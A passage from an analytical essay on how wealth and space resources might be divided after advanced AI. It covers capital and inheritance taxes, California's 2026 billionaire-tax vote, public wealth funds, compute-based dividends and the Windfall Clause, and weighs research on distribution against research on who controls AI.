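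The other countries can't leave China's leader out, because the scenario in *AI 2040* rests on an agreement between the United States and China, and a leader who expected to lose everything would have no reason to sign. One reader complained that *AI 2040* treats China as a single actor, although its leaders might lose power under a treaty that made ordinary Chinese people much richer. Another replied that without a treaty the leaders would lose the race to the United States, which would be worse for them.

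Expiry dates would be most useful here. The treaty could guarantee a government its territory and a generous income from the solar system, and leave the distant galaxies unassigned. The ruler would give up something he could not use for thousands of years. He might still refuse, because he would be trading his current bargaining power for a place in a later negotiation that he might not control. But the first offer should not include a permanent share of the universe merely because today's negotiators lose nothing by granting it.

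### Whether publishing a division makes people grab

*Contra AI 2040* also argues against publishing the Epilogue at all, because the prospect of a permanent division encourages reckless bets and resistance to safety measures. Policymakers read such scenarios, and as the argument spreads, people may shorten "an underclass is acceptable if everyone is rich" to "an underclass is acceptable". According to *Contra AI 2040*, the supplement acknowledges part of this danger, stating that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

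That last point is also the best argument against silence. People who hear nothing about the rules still have expectations, and many will assume that money or power will decide. "Permanent underclass" jokes were already circulating months before *AI 2040* came out. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander advises readers to stop worrying about the underclass and focus on more important things. That may calm some readers, but it gives an ambitious founder who thinks his shares will buy galaxies no reason to slow down.

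The effect of a publication depends on how it changes the expected reward for having more money. At 24,000 dollars per galaxy, an extra million dollars would buy about 42 galaxies. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that money will buy galaxies at all can expect about four from the extra million. If the Epilogue persuades him that the chance is 50 per cent, he can expect 21, and he has more reason to grab money. If he reads a credible proposal for equal claims that nobody can sell for Earth assets, and lowers his estimate to 2 per cent, he can expect less than one. Publishing can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to grab money, depending on the rule proposed and on what the reader believed before.

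The effect on safety measures is less clear than *Contra AI 2040* suggests. If the distribution of wealth becomes fixed when AGI arrives, a person with little wealth should welcome a delay, because it gives them more time to acquire some. A delay mainly hurts people who are already ahead, such as the owners of a leading AI company whose rivals are catching up. They have an ordinary commercial reason to resist delays, whether or not they think about the long-run distribution. Nobody has measured how much any of this changes behaviour, and the popularity of a joke is weak evidence that people are taking bigger risks.

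On balance, publicly discussing several possible rules seems better than silence, but a plan that lets people buy the new claims with old fortunes may be worse than silence. Another reason to publish, from Forethought, is that public discussion now could set the defaults from which countries and companies later negotiate. This makes it more important to choose the first published default carefully.

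If governments ever let wealth count toward people's shares, they could remove much of the incentive to grab more by measuring each person's wealth on a date before they announced the rule. Nobody could then increase their share by getting richer after the announcement. People would still have a reason to gather enough power to change the rule, whatever the date.

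## How to assess measures that could be adopted now

A debate about long-run inequality is worth having now only if somebody could act on it. There are plenty of proposals, from yearly taxes on large fortunes to funds that would give every citizen shares in AI companies. Most would raise somebody's income for a few years, but judging whether they would matter for longer takes four questions:

1. Does the measure change who owns what in the long run, or only what people receive for a while?
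2. Does it still work if capital moves abroad?
3. Can the people it binds repeal it?
4. Does it still work if a few people direct AI?

| Measure | Long-run shares | Capital moving abroad | Repeal | A few people directing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on large fortunes | Changes them if the rate is high enough | Fails without many countries | Easy for rich voters and donors to attack | Fails unless they agree to pay |
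| Tax on large inheritances | Changes them while owners still die | Owners can leave first | As above | Fails unless they agree to pay |
| Tax on natural resources | Hardly changes them yet | Works, because land can't move | Landowners would fight it, other owners less | Fails unless they agree to pay |
| Minimum spending by the rich | Changes them | Owners can leave | Easy to attack | Fails unless they comply |
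| Wider access to private investments | Helps people who have savings | Mostly works | Small investors would defend it | Shares pay only what they allow |
| Public wealth fund | Changes them if it reinvests enough | Works while courts honour its shares | A government can sell the shares | Helps only if its votes count |
| Dividend tied to computing power | Changes them if people save it | Works while governments can track chips | Citizens would defend it while they have influence | Fails unless they agree to pay |
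| Windfall Clause, a company's promise to share extreme profits | Depends on who gets the money and whether they save it | Business may move to a company that never signed | Depends on who can enforce the promise | Fails unless they keep their word |

The answers about people who direct AI are the most discouraging, because a government that can't make those people obey can't tax them either. *Dos Capital* accepts that a wealth tax could work on a single planet, because governments can control capital and pressure weaker countries. But those who hold the most power would have to want the tax, and voters probably won't be among them.

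### Taxing capital that can move

A tax changes long-run shares only if it stops the largest fortunes from growing faster than the rest. In one earlier example, a group's wealth grew at 27 per cent a year and everyone else's at 24. A yearly tax of about 2.4 per cent on the group's wealth would keep its share constant. A single tax of 5 per cent would only delay the rise in its share by a little over two years.

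Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive and permanent tax on capital. They think voters would accept it more easily than they would today, since nobody would need the prospect of riches to work hard. But owners can avoid the tax by investing elsewhere.

Suppose an investor has 100 worth of machines in each of two countries. One country raises its tax rate, and the investor leaves the old machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If the return is *r* and the investor reinvests all of it, the total after *t* years is 200(1 + *r*)ᵗ, of which 100 is still in the high-tax country. The low-tax country has twice as much when the total reaches 300, which happens when

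(1 + *r*)ᵗ = 1.5.

This takes a little over eight years at a 5 per cent return, roughly the decade that Trammell and Patel give. At 100 per cent, it takes about seven months.

The calculation assumes that the old machines keep their value. If machines lose a fraction *d* of their value each year, and the investor replaces them abroad, the condition becomes ((1 + *r*)/(1 − *d*))ᵗ = 1.5, where *r* is now the return after depreciation. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year, as in Albrecht's example of AI hardware, and the return is only 5 per cent, the low-tax country has twice as much capital after one year. So a country could lose its AI industry quickly even without explosive growth.

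Today a tax haven can't absorb much real industry because it has too few workers. Larger countries can also punish it with little harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that failed to report their American customers. With full automation, a haven would no longer need workers to absorb industry. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's capital attracted all new investment, it would have half of the world's capital after 14 years at a 5 per cent return, and after one year at 100 per cent. By then it might be too strong to punish. Investors might hesitate, though, to put everything they own under a government that no other country could restrain.

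Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax would work, and they describe the hope of agreeing on one as tenuous. AI might help by detecting evasion and making threats of punishment more credible.

### California's vote

A government can also tax its residents on everything they own, wherever the machines are. Owners then have to move away to avoid the tax, and some will. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of billionaires living in the state, mostly to pay for health care. A Stanford study reported by CBS News found that departing billionaires, including the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had already removed about 540 billion dollars, or 30 per cent, of the wealth the tax would have covered. Fortune (2026) mentioned estimates of more than a trillion dollars.

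The Stanford study also suggested that the tax might raise only 30 billion dollars, not the 100 billion its sponsors expected. The departures explain only part of the shortfall, since 5 per cent of the remaining 1.26 trillion dollars would still be 63 billion. Moving to another American state is much easier than moving to another country, so a national tax would probably drive away fewer people. The investor Vinod Khosla, who opposed Proposition 40, wants the federal government to tax capital more heavily and to exempt people who earn less than 100,000 dollars.

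California voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing financial assets. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, only another ballot measure, not the legislature, can undo the ban. The campaign for a wealth tax has therefore led to a ban on such taxes, although the union behind Proposition 40 has said it may try again in 2028.

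The campaign also shows that rich people can fight a measure for a small fraction of what it would cost them. More than 400 million dollars went into the fight over Proposition 40 and two related measures, and over 90 per cent of it opposed the tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California's ultra-rich would harm the economy* (2026). The opposition's spending was roughly 1 per cent of the tax bill if the tax would have raised 30 billion dollars, and less than half a per cent if it would have raised 100 billion. Money may not have decided the vote, since the Democratic governor and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax.

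Taxes on high incomes did better with voters. Washington voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above a million dollars, Colorado voters adopted a rate of 8.4 per cent above the same level, and California voters extended an existing tax increase on incomes above 371,000 dollars. But income taxes of this kind usually don't tax gains on shares until the owner sells them, so they would do little to slow the growth of a fortune that its owner never needs to sell.

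### Albrecht's objection

Trammell and Patel call a global progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that a global tax would stop owners from moving their capital but not from spending it. If the tax pushes the after-tax return below the minimum that savers require, they save less until machines are scarce enough to bring the return back to that minimum. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

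Suppose output is 100, capital earns a third of it, the elasticity of substitution is 1, savers require 5 per cent after tax, and machines don't wear out. A tax of 50 per cent on capital income means capital must earn 10 per cent before tax. In the standard model, the capital stock eventually shrinks by about 65 per cent and output falls to 71. Wages fall from 67 to 47, while the tax raises 12. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up with 59, 8 less than before.

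Yet workers' share of all income has risen from 67 to 83 per cent. The tax has made workers poorer but incomes more equal, so Albrecht and his opponents can both be right. *Dos Capital* suggests that Albrecht may care about how much workers have, whereas Trammell and Patel are asking about inequality.

The objection that the tax would reduce wages is strongest for a long transition in which people still work. Even then, the full effect on wages would take years, because owners can't undo their investment in existing machines when a tax arrives. Once machines do everything, there are hardly any wages left to reduce, and people who own no capital benefit from almost any transfer. The tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept, and they expect it to do so more than it would today because an automated economy grows by saving.

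Albrecht also notes, crediting the economist Basil Halperin, that governments could tax consumption or land instead. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. The tax could keep everyone supplied with goods, but ownership would continue to concentrate. Their claim that there is only one remedy is therefore too strong if the aim is to equalise consumption, but more plausible if it is to spread ownership. Even then, a state could use the revenue from a consumption tax to buy shares for its citizens.

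### Inheritances, land and compulsory spending

Taxes on large inheritances probably reduce saving less than other taxes on capital do. People tend to care more about their own future spending than about their heirs', and around half of what they leave is money they hadn't spent because they died sooner than they had planned for. Trammell and Patel would combine the tax with a subsidy for small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn.

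The effect of an inheritance tax depends on how often owners die. A 40 per cent tax once every 30 years takes about as much as a yearly tax of 1.7 per cent. If owners lived for 300 years, the same tax would take about as much as a yearly tax of 0.17 per cent. *Dos Capital* doesn't expect the richest people, or AIs that own property, to die at all. An inheritance tax adopted now could still matter for several decades, which may include the years when people settle who owns the first automated industries.

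Natural resources are easier to tax because nobody can move land abroad, and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But a tax can't take more than the resource earns, or nobody will want to own it. If the state took all of the roughly 5 per cent of income that natural resources earn and divided it equally, a person with no assets would receive 5 per cent of the average income. After hundredfold growth this would be five times today's average, so the tax could end poverty. It would reduce inequality only slightly. If the Gini coefficient for income would otherwise be 0.95, the tax would lower it to about 0.90.

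The limit is higher if urban land counts as a natural resource, since much of its value comes from the people nearby. The resource share could also rise towards 100 per cent if robots and solar panels filled the available space. That possibility is a reason to establish the principle early, while resources are a small part of most fortunes and fewer owners would fight the tax. Officials would still have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, which is hard even now.

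A minimum spending rule would directly limit how quickly the fastest-growing fortunes grow. Trammell and Patel compare it to the spending requirement for American foundations. If capital earns 30 per cent a year and most people reinvest four fifths of that, their wealth grows by 24 per cent a year. The wealth of anyone required to spend 6 per cent of it each year could grow no faster. If the state confiscated any of the required amount that an owner failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain level.

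The rule would be hard to write. An owner might count research as spending, although it makes his companies more valuable. *Dos Capital* predicts enormous waste, since people would have to use up resources they would rather keep. If campaign donations counted as spending, the rule would also push the richest people to buy influence.

### Private investments and basic capital

Some measures would help people own capital directly. Governments could let banks invest savers' deposits more freely, or make it easier for small investors to pool their money. They could also encourage private companies to list their shares by taxing them more heavily than public ones. Over 20 years, 1,000 dollars grows to about 38,000 at a return of 20 per cent and to about 190,000 at 30 per cent, so access to the best investments could matter a great deal. Wider access would not help people who have no savings, and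 it would not change differences in saving rates.

Trammell and Patel mention an extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the leading countries merge their AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. Everyone could then buy shares in the most valuable industry. But fewer companies would mean fewer people directing AI, unless the merger came with new rules about control.

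Universal basic capital would give shares to people who can't afford to buy them. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic has proposed capital accounts and insurance against lower wages as measures governments could start now. It would reserve regular payments to everyone, and the new taxes to fund them, for unprecedented unemployment. The proposal doesn't commit Anthropic to give anyone shares.

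Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, found that basic capital funded by taxes on other savers would make low-skilled people from the present middle generations better off, but would reduce growth and welfare in the long run. Recipients might also sell their shares, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers, unless the law forbade it.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks these schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. A basic income gives the least, because it depends on the state's continuing ability to tax companies. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote them, while basic capital lets citizens own the shares themselves. In both cases, the shareholders still receive dividends if the company moves abroad, so ownership is safer than a promise of payments funded by a national tax.

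Citizens might not need this extra safety. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every rich country already supports large groups whose work has little market value, above all the elderly. However, the elderly vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. People who own the machines might not feel the same about people who own nothing.

To show what stronger control would look like, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines with a switch to turn them off. Citizens could then withhold capital as workers now withhold labour. This is the only scheme here that might still work if a hostile group took over the government, provided the group couldn't disable the switches. But criminals or foreign agents could steal the switches and shut down important infrastructure.

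### OpenAI's public wealth fund

The best-known proposal for a fund comes from OpenAI, which would help to pay for it. Its policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests that governments and AI companies work out together how to finance a fund that gives every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund could buy shares in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and pay its returns to citizens. Small (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* that the paper also proposes shifting taxes from payrolls to capital gains. Altman described the paper as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

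Investing in a wide range of firms is sensible, since the companies that build AI may not profit most from it. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, objects that the plan would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. A fund could soften these swings by basing its payments on its average value over several years, but averaging couldn't make up for a permanent fall in value.

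The fund's effect on long-run shares of capital depends on how much it pays out. Suppose it owns 5 per cent of all capital, the return is 25 per cent, and everyone else reinvests four fifths of their returns. If the fund pays out everything it earns, including the rise in its share prices, it will own only 0.14 per cent of all capital after 20 years. To stay at 5 per cent, it must also reinvest four fifths of its returns. It can therefore pay citizens about 5 per cent of its value each year without its share of capital falling, though politicians facing an election would be tempted to pay more.

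In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was discussing giving 5 per cent of its shares, worth nearly 43 billion dollars, to the federal government, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted every American AI developer to contribute the same proportion. OpenAI's contribution would come to about 125 dollars per American, and a fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would send each person about 6 dollars. If the company became a hundred times as valuable, the payment would be about 600 dollars a year.

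The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes a much larger transfer planned by Senator Bernie Sanders. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, give the government votes and board seats, and pay the returns to citizens. The bill would be better than OpenAI's offer if founders would otherwise keep all the votes. But it would give those votes to whoever controls the government, which could make it easier for a country's leaders to seize power.

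Neither plan had become law as of the latest reports, and a fund would probably need an act of Congress. The government already owns shares in other companies, though not through a fund for citizens. In 2025 it took nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without seats on the board (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). It also holds a special share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto decisions such as plant closures.

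Public stakes in AI companies also might not last. After the financial crisis of the late 2000s, the government took large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG, then sold them when the companies had recovered. A future government could sell AI shares just as easily, unless the law placed them with trustees the government couldn't replace at will. While the government kept the shares, it would face a conflict of interest, because a rule that delayed a dangerous model could reduce the dividend voters received.

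### Dividends tied to computing power

A fixed payment would lose its importance in a fast-growing economy. If average income grew by 30 per cent a year, the payment would shrink relative to that average to about one 190th of its original size within 20 years. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* avoids this because its size follows the amount of computing power. According to the scenario, as quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the government pays American adults most of what it collects in permit fees for computing and robots.

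Benzinga reports that the scenario's dividend starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. Astral Codex Ten reports that it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and gives a higher figure for 2035. The exact sums matter little, and Windfall Trust reports that critics dispute the scenario's assumptions about how fast AI would speed up research and spread through the economy.

Fees on computing power may be harder to escape than other taxes on capital. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect, so owners have almost nowhere else to take them. A country that charged high fees on its own would lack this protection, because companies could build their next data centres in other countries.

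People who spend the whole dividend live comfortably but build up no capital. Those who save part of it can narrow the gap with the existing rich, as long as the dividend grows as fast as the largest fortunes. The dividend would also create a new inequality between countries. Benzinga reports that adults outside the United States and China receive an average of 10,000 dollars in 2035, a hundredth of the American payment. Countries without AI companies would depend on a foreign government that their citizens can't vote out.

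In April 2026 Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress from New York, proposed a simpler version, an "AI dividend" in response to possible mass unemployment (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026).

A dividend can give the state a reason to prefer that a few firms control AI. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that a basic income is easier to finance when a few firms control most advanced AI, because they earn larger profits. Competition reduces those profits, but it also lowers prices, so people need less money to live well. A government that protected a monopoly to finance the dividend would give more power to the people most able to stop paying it.

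### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise to share their profits without waiting for a law. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020, a firm commits in advance to give away part of its profits if AI makes it extraordinarily rich. Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the idea has "mostly sat on the shelf since".

A company's promise to give away money if it comes to dominate the economy is easiest to obtain before anyone knows who will win, as is a deal between two countries racing to superintelligence. If a company promises a trillion dollars and thinks its chance of dominating is one in a thousand, the expected cost is a billion dollars. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is 100 billion dollars. OpenAI alone is now worth over 850 billion dollars, so investors would object more strongly than they would have when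 dominance seemed less likely.

The wording of a promise to share profits would matter as much as the percentage. A company that spent all its revenue on training its next model might report no profit and owe nothing. It could also move its best technology to a new company that had never signed the promise. A promise to issue shares to an independent trust once the company reached a certain valuation would avoid some of these problems and give the recipients capital instead of a single payment. The trust would need a right to sue, or the directors could cancel the promise when it became expensive.

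Related proposals would start smaller. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global system of dividends, which would reach people in countries without AI companies. Valenti suggests beginning with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity used by large AI data centres. At 3 dollars, a data centre that drew a gigawatt all year would pay about 26 million dollars, or 8 cents per American. A fee that small wouldn't change anyone's share of wealth, but a government could use it to build and test a payment system before it had much money to distribute.

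## How to weigh this debate against work on who directs AI

Most of the measures in the previous section would fail if a few people directed AI and refused to share. That is a good reason to work first on control, meaning whether AI systems obey people and which people they obey, but it may not be a sufficient one. If a thousand people already work on the larger of two problems and ten on the smaller, the next person might achieve more by joining the ten.

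### Which problem to put first

*Dos Capital* puts control first, suggesting that "the distribution of wealth among humans" may be "the wrong question" once AI has replaced all labour, since nobody has explained why people would still own the capital, make the decisions or even survive. The best argument for this view is that a bad division of wealth is easier to repair than a loss of control. Voters who still govern an automated country can tax the owners of capital, and *Dos Capital* expects them to do so on a massive scale, but if voters have lost power, the new rulers could undo even a perfectly equal division.

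The argument assumes that voters keep their power while wealth becomes concentrated. *Dos Capital* accepts that great wealth soon turns into power, and quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says he can no longer claim, as he used to, that technology billionaires don't buy political influence. A reader of the post added that extreme inequality may leave a society too unstable to keep either property rights or democracy. If so, the division of wealth could determine who ends up in control.

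In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba want work on distribution to start now. They announce an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and write that "we cannot afford to waste time waiting for certainty". The best argument for starting now is that a government can't design, test and legislate a national dividend in the month when wages collapse, so somebody has to do the groundwork earlier.

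Space governance has even less groundwork. Forethought thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely. It thinks large-scale settlement may happen only a few years after people realise it is coming. But there may be few experts in space governance to convince, so a handful of people could have an unusually large effect.

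Others would work on control and distribution together. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes steering AI responsibly and preparing society for its effects as "two sides of the same challenge". Forethought's more specific reason is that the board of a project that builds superintelligence would probably decide whom the AI obeys. If superintelligent labour then became 99 per cent of the economy, the same board would also decide who received nearly all the output.

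A promise to share the gains could also make AI development safer. Forethought suggests that China might let the United States develop AI alone, and therefore more slowly, if China could count on a share of the benefits and on keeping its sovereignty. But some measures could improve distribution while making control of AI worse. Senator Sanders's bill might do this by giving the government votes in AI companies.

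### A simple comparison

One way to compare the two problems is to multiply three numbers:

value of added effort = *p* × *v* × *e*

Here *p* is the probability that the problem decides how well the long-run future goes, *v* is the share of the future's value that depends on it, and *e* is the chance that a fixed amount of extra effort, such as one researcher's career, changes the result from bad to good. To avoid counting the same future twice, *p* for distribution should cover only futures in which control turns out acceptably and the division of wealth still makes a large difference.

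The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Distribution | Control |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, probability that the problem decides the outcome | 10% | 30% |
| *v*, share of value at stake | 20% | 80% |
| *e*, chance that the effort changes the result | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Product | 0.002% | 0.012% |

Control's product is six times as large as distribution's, even though a researcher in this example is twice as likely to make a difference on distribution. The order reverses if *e* for distribution is above 0.6 per cent, or if *p* for control is below 5 per cent. Raising *v* for distribution can't reverse it alone, because control would still be slightly ahead even if *v* were 100 per cent. So showing that galaxies are enormously valuable isn't enough to establish that dividing them up deserves more effort than control. But doubling all three numbers for distribution would multiply its product by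 eight and put it ahead.

If each of the six numbers could be off by a factor of two in either direction, with *v* capped at 100 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 240. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. *Dos Capital* would lower *p* for distribution, because it doubts that human property will survive at all. The critics of *AI 2040* would raise *v*, because they think resources buy years of life. Someone who expects AI to surpass people soon at all policy research would lower *e* for anything that can wait.

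The closest published calculation is in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which approximates the value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F* is how good the future will be on average if people avoid that loss, as a percentage of roughly the best they could achieve. If *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, raising *F* by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to the value of the future, while raising *S* by one point adds only 0.1.

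Forethought also compares closing 1 per cent of the gap between *F* and its maximum with doing the same for *S*, which favours work on *F* by a factor of 36. Across the range of estimates it considers reasonable, the factor runs from 1.9 to 9,801, and its own guess is around 100. It thinks *F* is 10 to 100 times as neglected as *S* but 10 to 100 times as hard to improve. Together, these guesses favour work on *F* by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Forethought concludes only that work on the two is at least roughly comparable in value, which is sensible because it considers its estimate of difficulty the least certain of these guesses.

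The advantage shrinks as the risk of catastrophe grows. In a reply under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill explains that if *F* is 10 per cent, a point of *F* is worth more than a point of *S* as long as the risk is below 90 per cent. At a risk of 80 per cent, a point of *F* is worth only twice as much as a point of *S*.

Control of AI affects both sides of Forethought's comparison, because a takeover by AI would mainly lower *S* and a takeover by a few people would mostly lower *F*. Work on *F* includes preventing dictatorship and deciding what values AI should have, as well as dividing space resources. The calculation is therefore not evidence that shares of wealth matter more than who directs AI.

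### How much attention each problem gets

The chance that extra effort helps depends partly on how much effort there already is. AI safety now has a lot of money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts funding from the field's largest funder at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which often relies on best guesses, lists expected 2026 grants from all the main funders that total about $1.8 billion, with some double counting.

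The economic side also has large funds. Besides the OpenAI Foundation's 250 million dollars, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes a commitment of 200 million. But most of the work these funds plan to support concerns jobs, retraining and unemployment pay over the next few years. Ownership stakes are one of Anthropic's five priorities, and long-term economic security is one of the OpenAI Foundation's three. If each fund divided its money equally between its priorities, these two priorities would receive about 123 million dollars, possibly over several years. Most of that would pay for trials of capital accounts and dividends, and hardly any would pay for studying shares of wealth over centuries.

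Smaller grants show the same difference. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces a million dollars for 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses. One of the 14 compares ways of spreading ownership, including employee ownership and social wealth funds. Coefficient Giving recently approved 160 million dollars for one new organisation that works on alignment.

Staff counts are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The author estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and one argued from past revisions that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The lists have no category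 for the distribution of wealth. They include a two-person organisation that studies lock-in and eight people at Forethought. They would not include university economists who study inequality.

These totals also overstate how much attention goes to who directs AI. Much of the technical work is meant to make AI systems reliable and obedient, which would help a dictator as much as a parliament. Forethought notes that many people worry about autocracy but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

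The public cares about both problems in their near-term forms. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021 but hardly changed since 2023. Worry about job loss is still rising. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* puts job loss second among voters' worries about AI, just behind whether they can trust the models. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI now matters more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion.

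In a survey of 16 concerns about AI that Travis M. describes on the website Clearer Thinking, people ranked misinformation, scams and authoritarian control clearly above the rest. So at least some of the public seems to agree that control comes first. But these polls don't show whether people would care much about who should own the stars, because fear of losing a job next year isn't an opinion about that.

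Policy proposals tend to put control first. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems now, but would save public wealth funds and equity sharing for a time of unprecedented unemployment. This order is in Anthropic's interest because it delays any sharing of the company's own equity. The White House accord also covers monitoring and audits but not ownership. California voters did consider a wealth tax, but they rejected it and banned others.

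### One more researcher or the whole field

Suppose that the two problems are equally hard, and that each doubling of the number of people in a field produces the same amount of progress, so each new person adds less than the one before. In the invented example, *p* × *v* is 24 per cent for control and 2 per cent for distribution, so doubling the number of people working on control is worth 12 times as much as doubling the number working on distribution.

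The answer for a single researcher can be the opposite. If 1,100 people work on control and 50 on long-run distribution, adding one person produces a percentage increase 22 times larger in the smaller field. The researcher would then do nearly twice as much good there. This advantage would disappear if the smaller field had more than about 90 people. Nobody seems to have counted the people in that field, and the count depends on whether one includes economists who study ordinary inequality.

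But the choice that is good for her would be bad if everyone made it. With these numbers, the best split of the 1,150 people is about 88 on distribution and the rest on control, so moving 38 people from control to distribution would help. Moving 550 would harm work on control more than three times as much as it would help work on distribution.

Two corrections could cancel her advantage. A very small field may lack data, jobs and officials who will listen, so its first members may achieve less than the doubling rule predicts. Later AI systems may also redo or overtake early work on distant problems. Forethought thinks this often justifies valuing such work much less, and gives a 90 per cent reduction as an example. With that reduction, she would do more than five times as much good by working on control.

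She might also do more good in a neglected part of control than in either field as a whole. Suppose half of control's importance lies in stopping a few people from seizing AI, and only 100 people work on that. One more person working on it would be worth three times as much as one more on distribution, before any reduction for later AI.

The best use of money can differ from the best use of people's time. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. An experienced safety researcher who left would therefore be harder to replace than a donor who gave elsewhere. Anthropic's fund makes no grants below $1 million and doesn't accept applications from people applying in a personal capacity. A donor with $100,000 could fund a small theoretical study of long-run shares that the large economic funds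 would turn away.

### Mistakes in making the comparison

The same institutions often decide both who controls AI and how the wealth from it is distributed, so the two problems overlap. The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and it also plans to give away a billion dollars, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). Replacing a few of the Foundation's board members could change who directs OpenAI and who receives some of the wealth from it.

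A project's side effects on control can matter more than its direct effect on distribution. Suppose a researcher's work on a plan to share the benefits of AI between countries has the 0.1 per cent chance of improving distribution given in the table. It also has a 0.01 per cent chance of making possible an agreement that prevents a bad outcome on control. The side effect contributes 0.0024 per cent to the value of her work, more than the 0.002 per cent from distribution.

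Failures on the two problems may also occur together. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and *F* is 19 per cent. In the badly run one, the risk is 38 per cent and *F* is 1 per cent. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world. The average *F* of the future they save is therefore 1.9 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent found by averaging *F* across the two worlds. Preventing disasters is still worthwhile in this example, but it would be worth much more if the surviving institutions were better.

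It is also a mistake to reject the question of distribution because it matters only if people survive, somebody enforces property claims and voters don't simply redistribute everything. Seb Krier, quoted in *Dos Capital*, finds such long-term predictions interesting but rarely a sufficient basis for decisive action now, because each depends on so many assumptions. That is a good reason for a low *p*, but a problem with a low *p* can still deserve some work if few people study it. *Dos Capital* calls the discussion "still worth having", though it treats the scenario as absurd.

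Research on controlling superintelligence is conditional too, since nobody has built superintelligence. Forethought recalls that ten years ago work on AI takeover seemed extraordinarily speculative, and there was almost nowhere to do it. This is one example, picked after it succeeded, so it shows only that a speculative question can become practical. Forethought also suggests working on small versions of future problems. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for larger claims.

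Leaving out the condition is just as bad. Someone who omitted the table's 10 per cent, and so treated distribution as certain to matter, would get a product of 0.02 per cent for distribution and wrongly rank it above control.

Debate can also do harm. *Contra AI 2040* warned that talk of a permanent division may encourage people to race for wealth. In the invented example, distribution work does more harm than good if it raises the chance of a bad result on control by more than about one in 12,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so whether the work raises or lowers that chance matters more than any estimate of how much.

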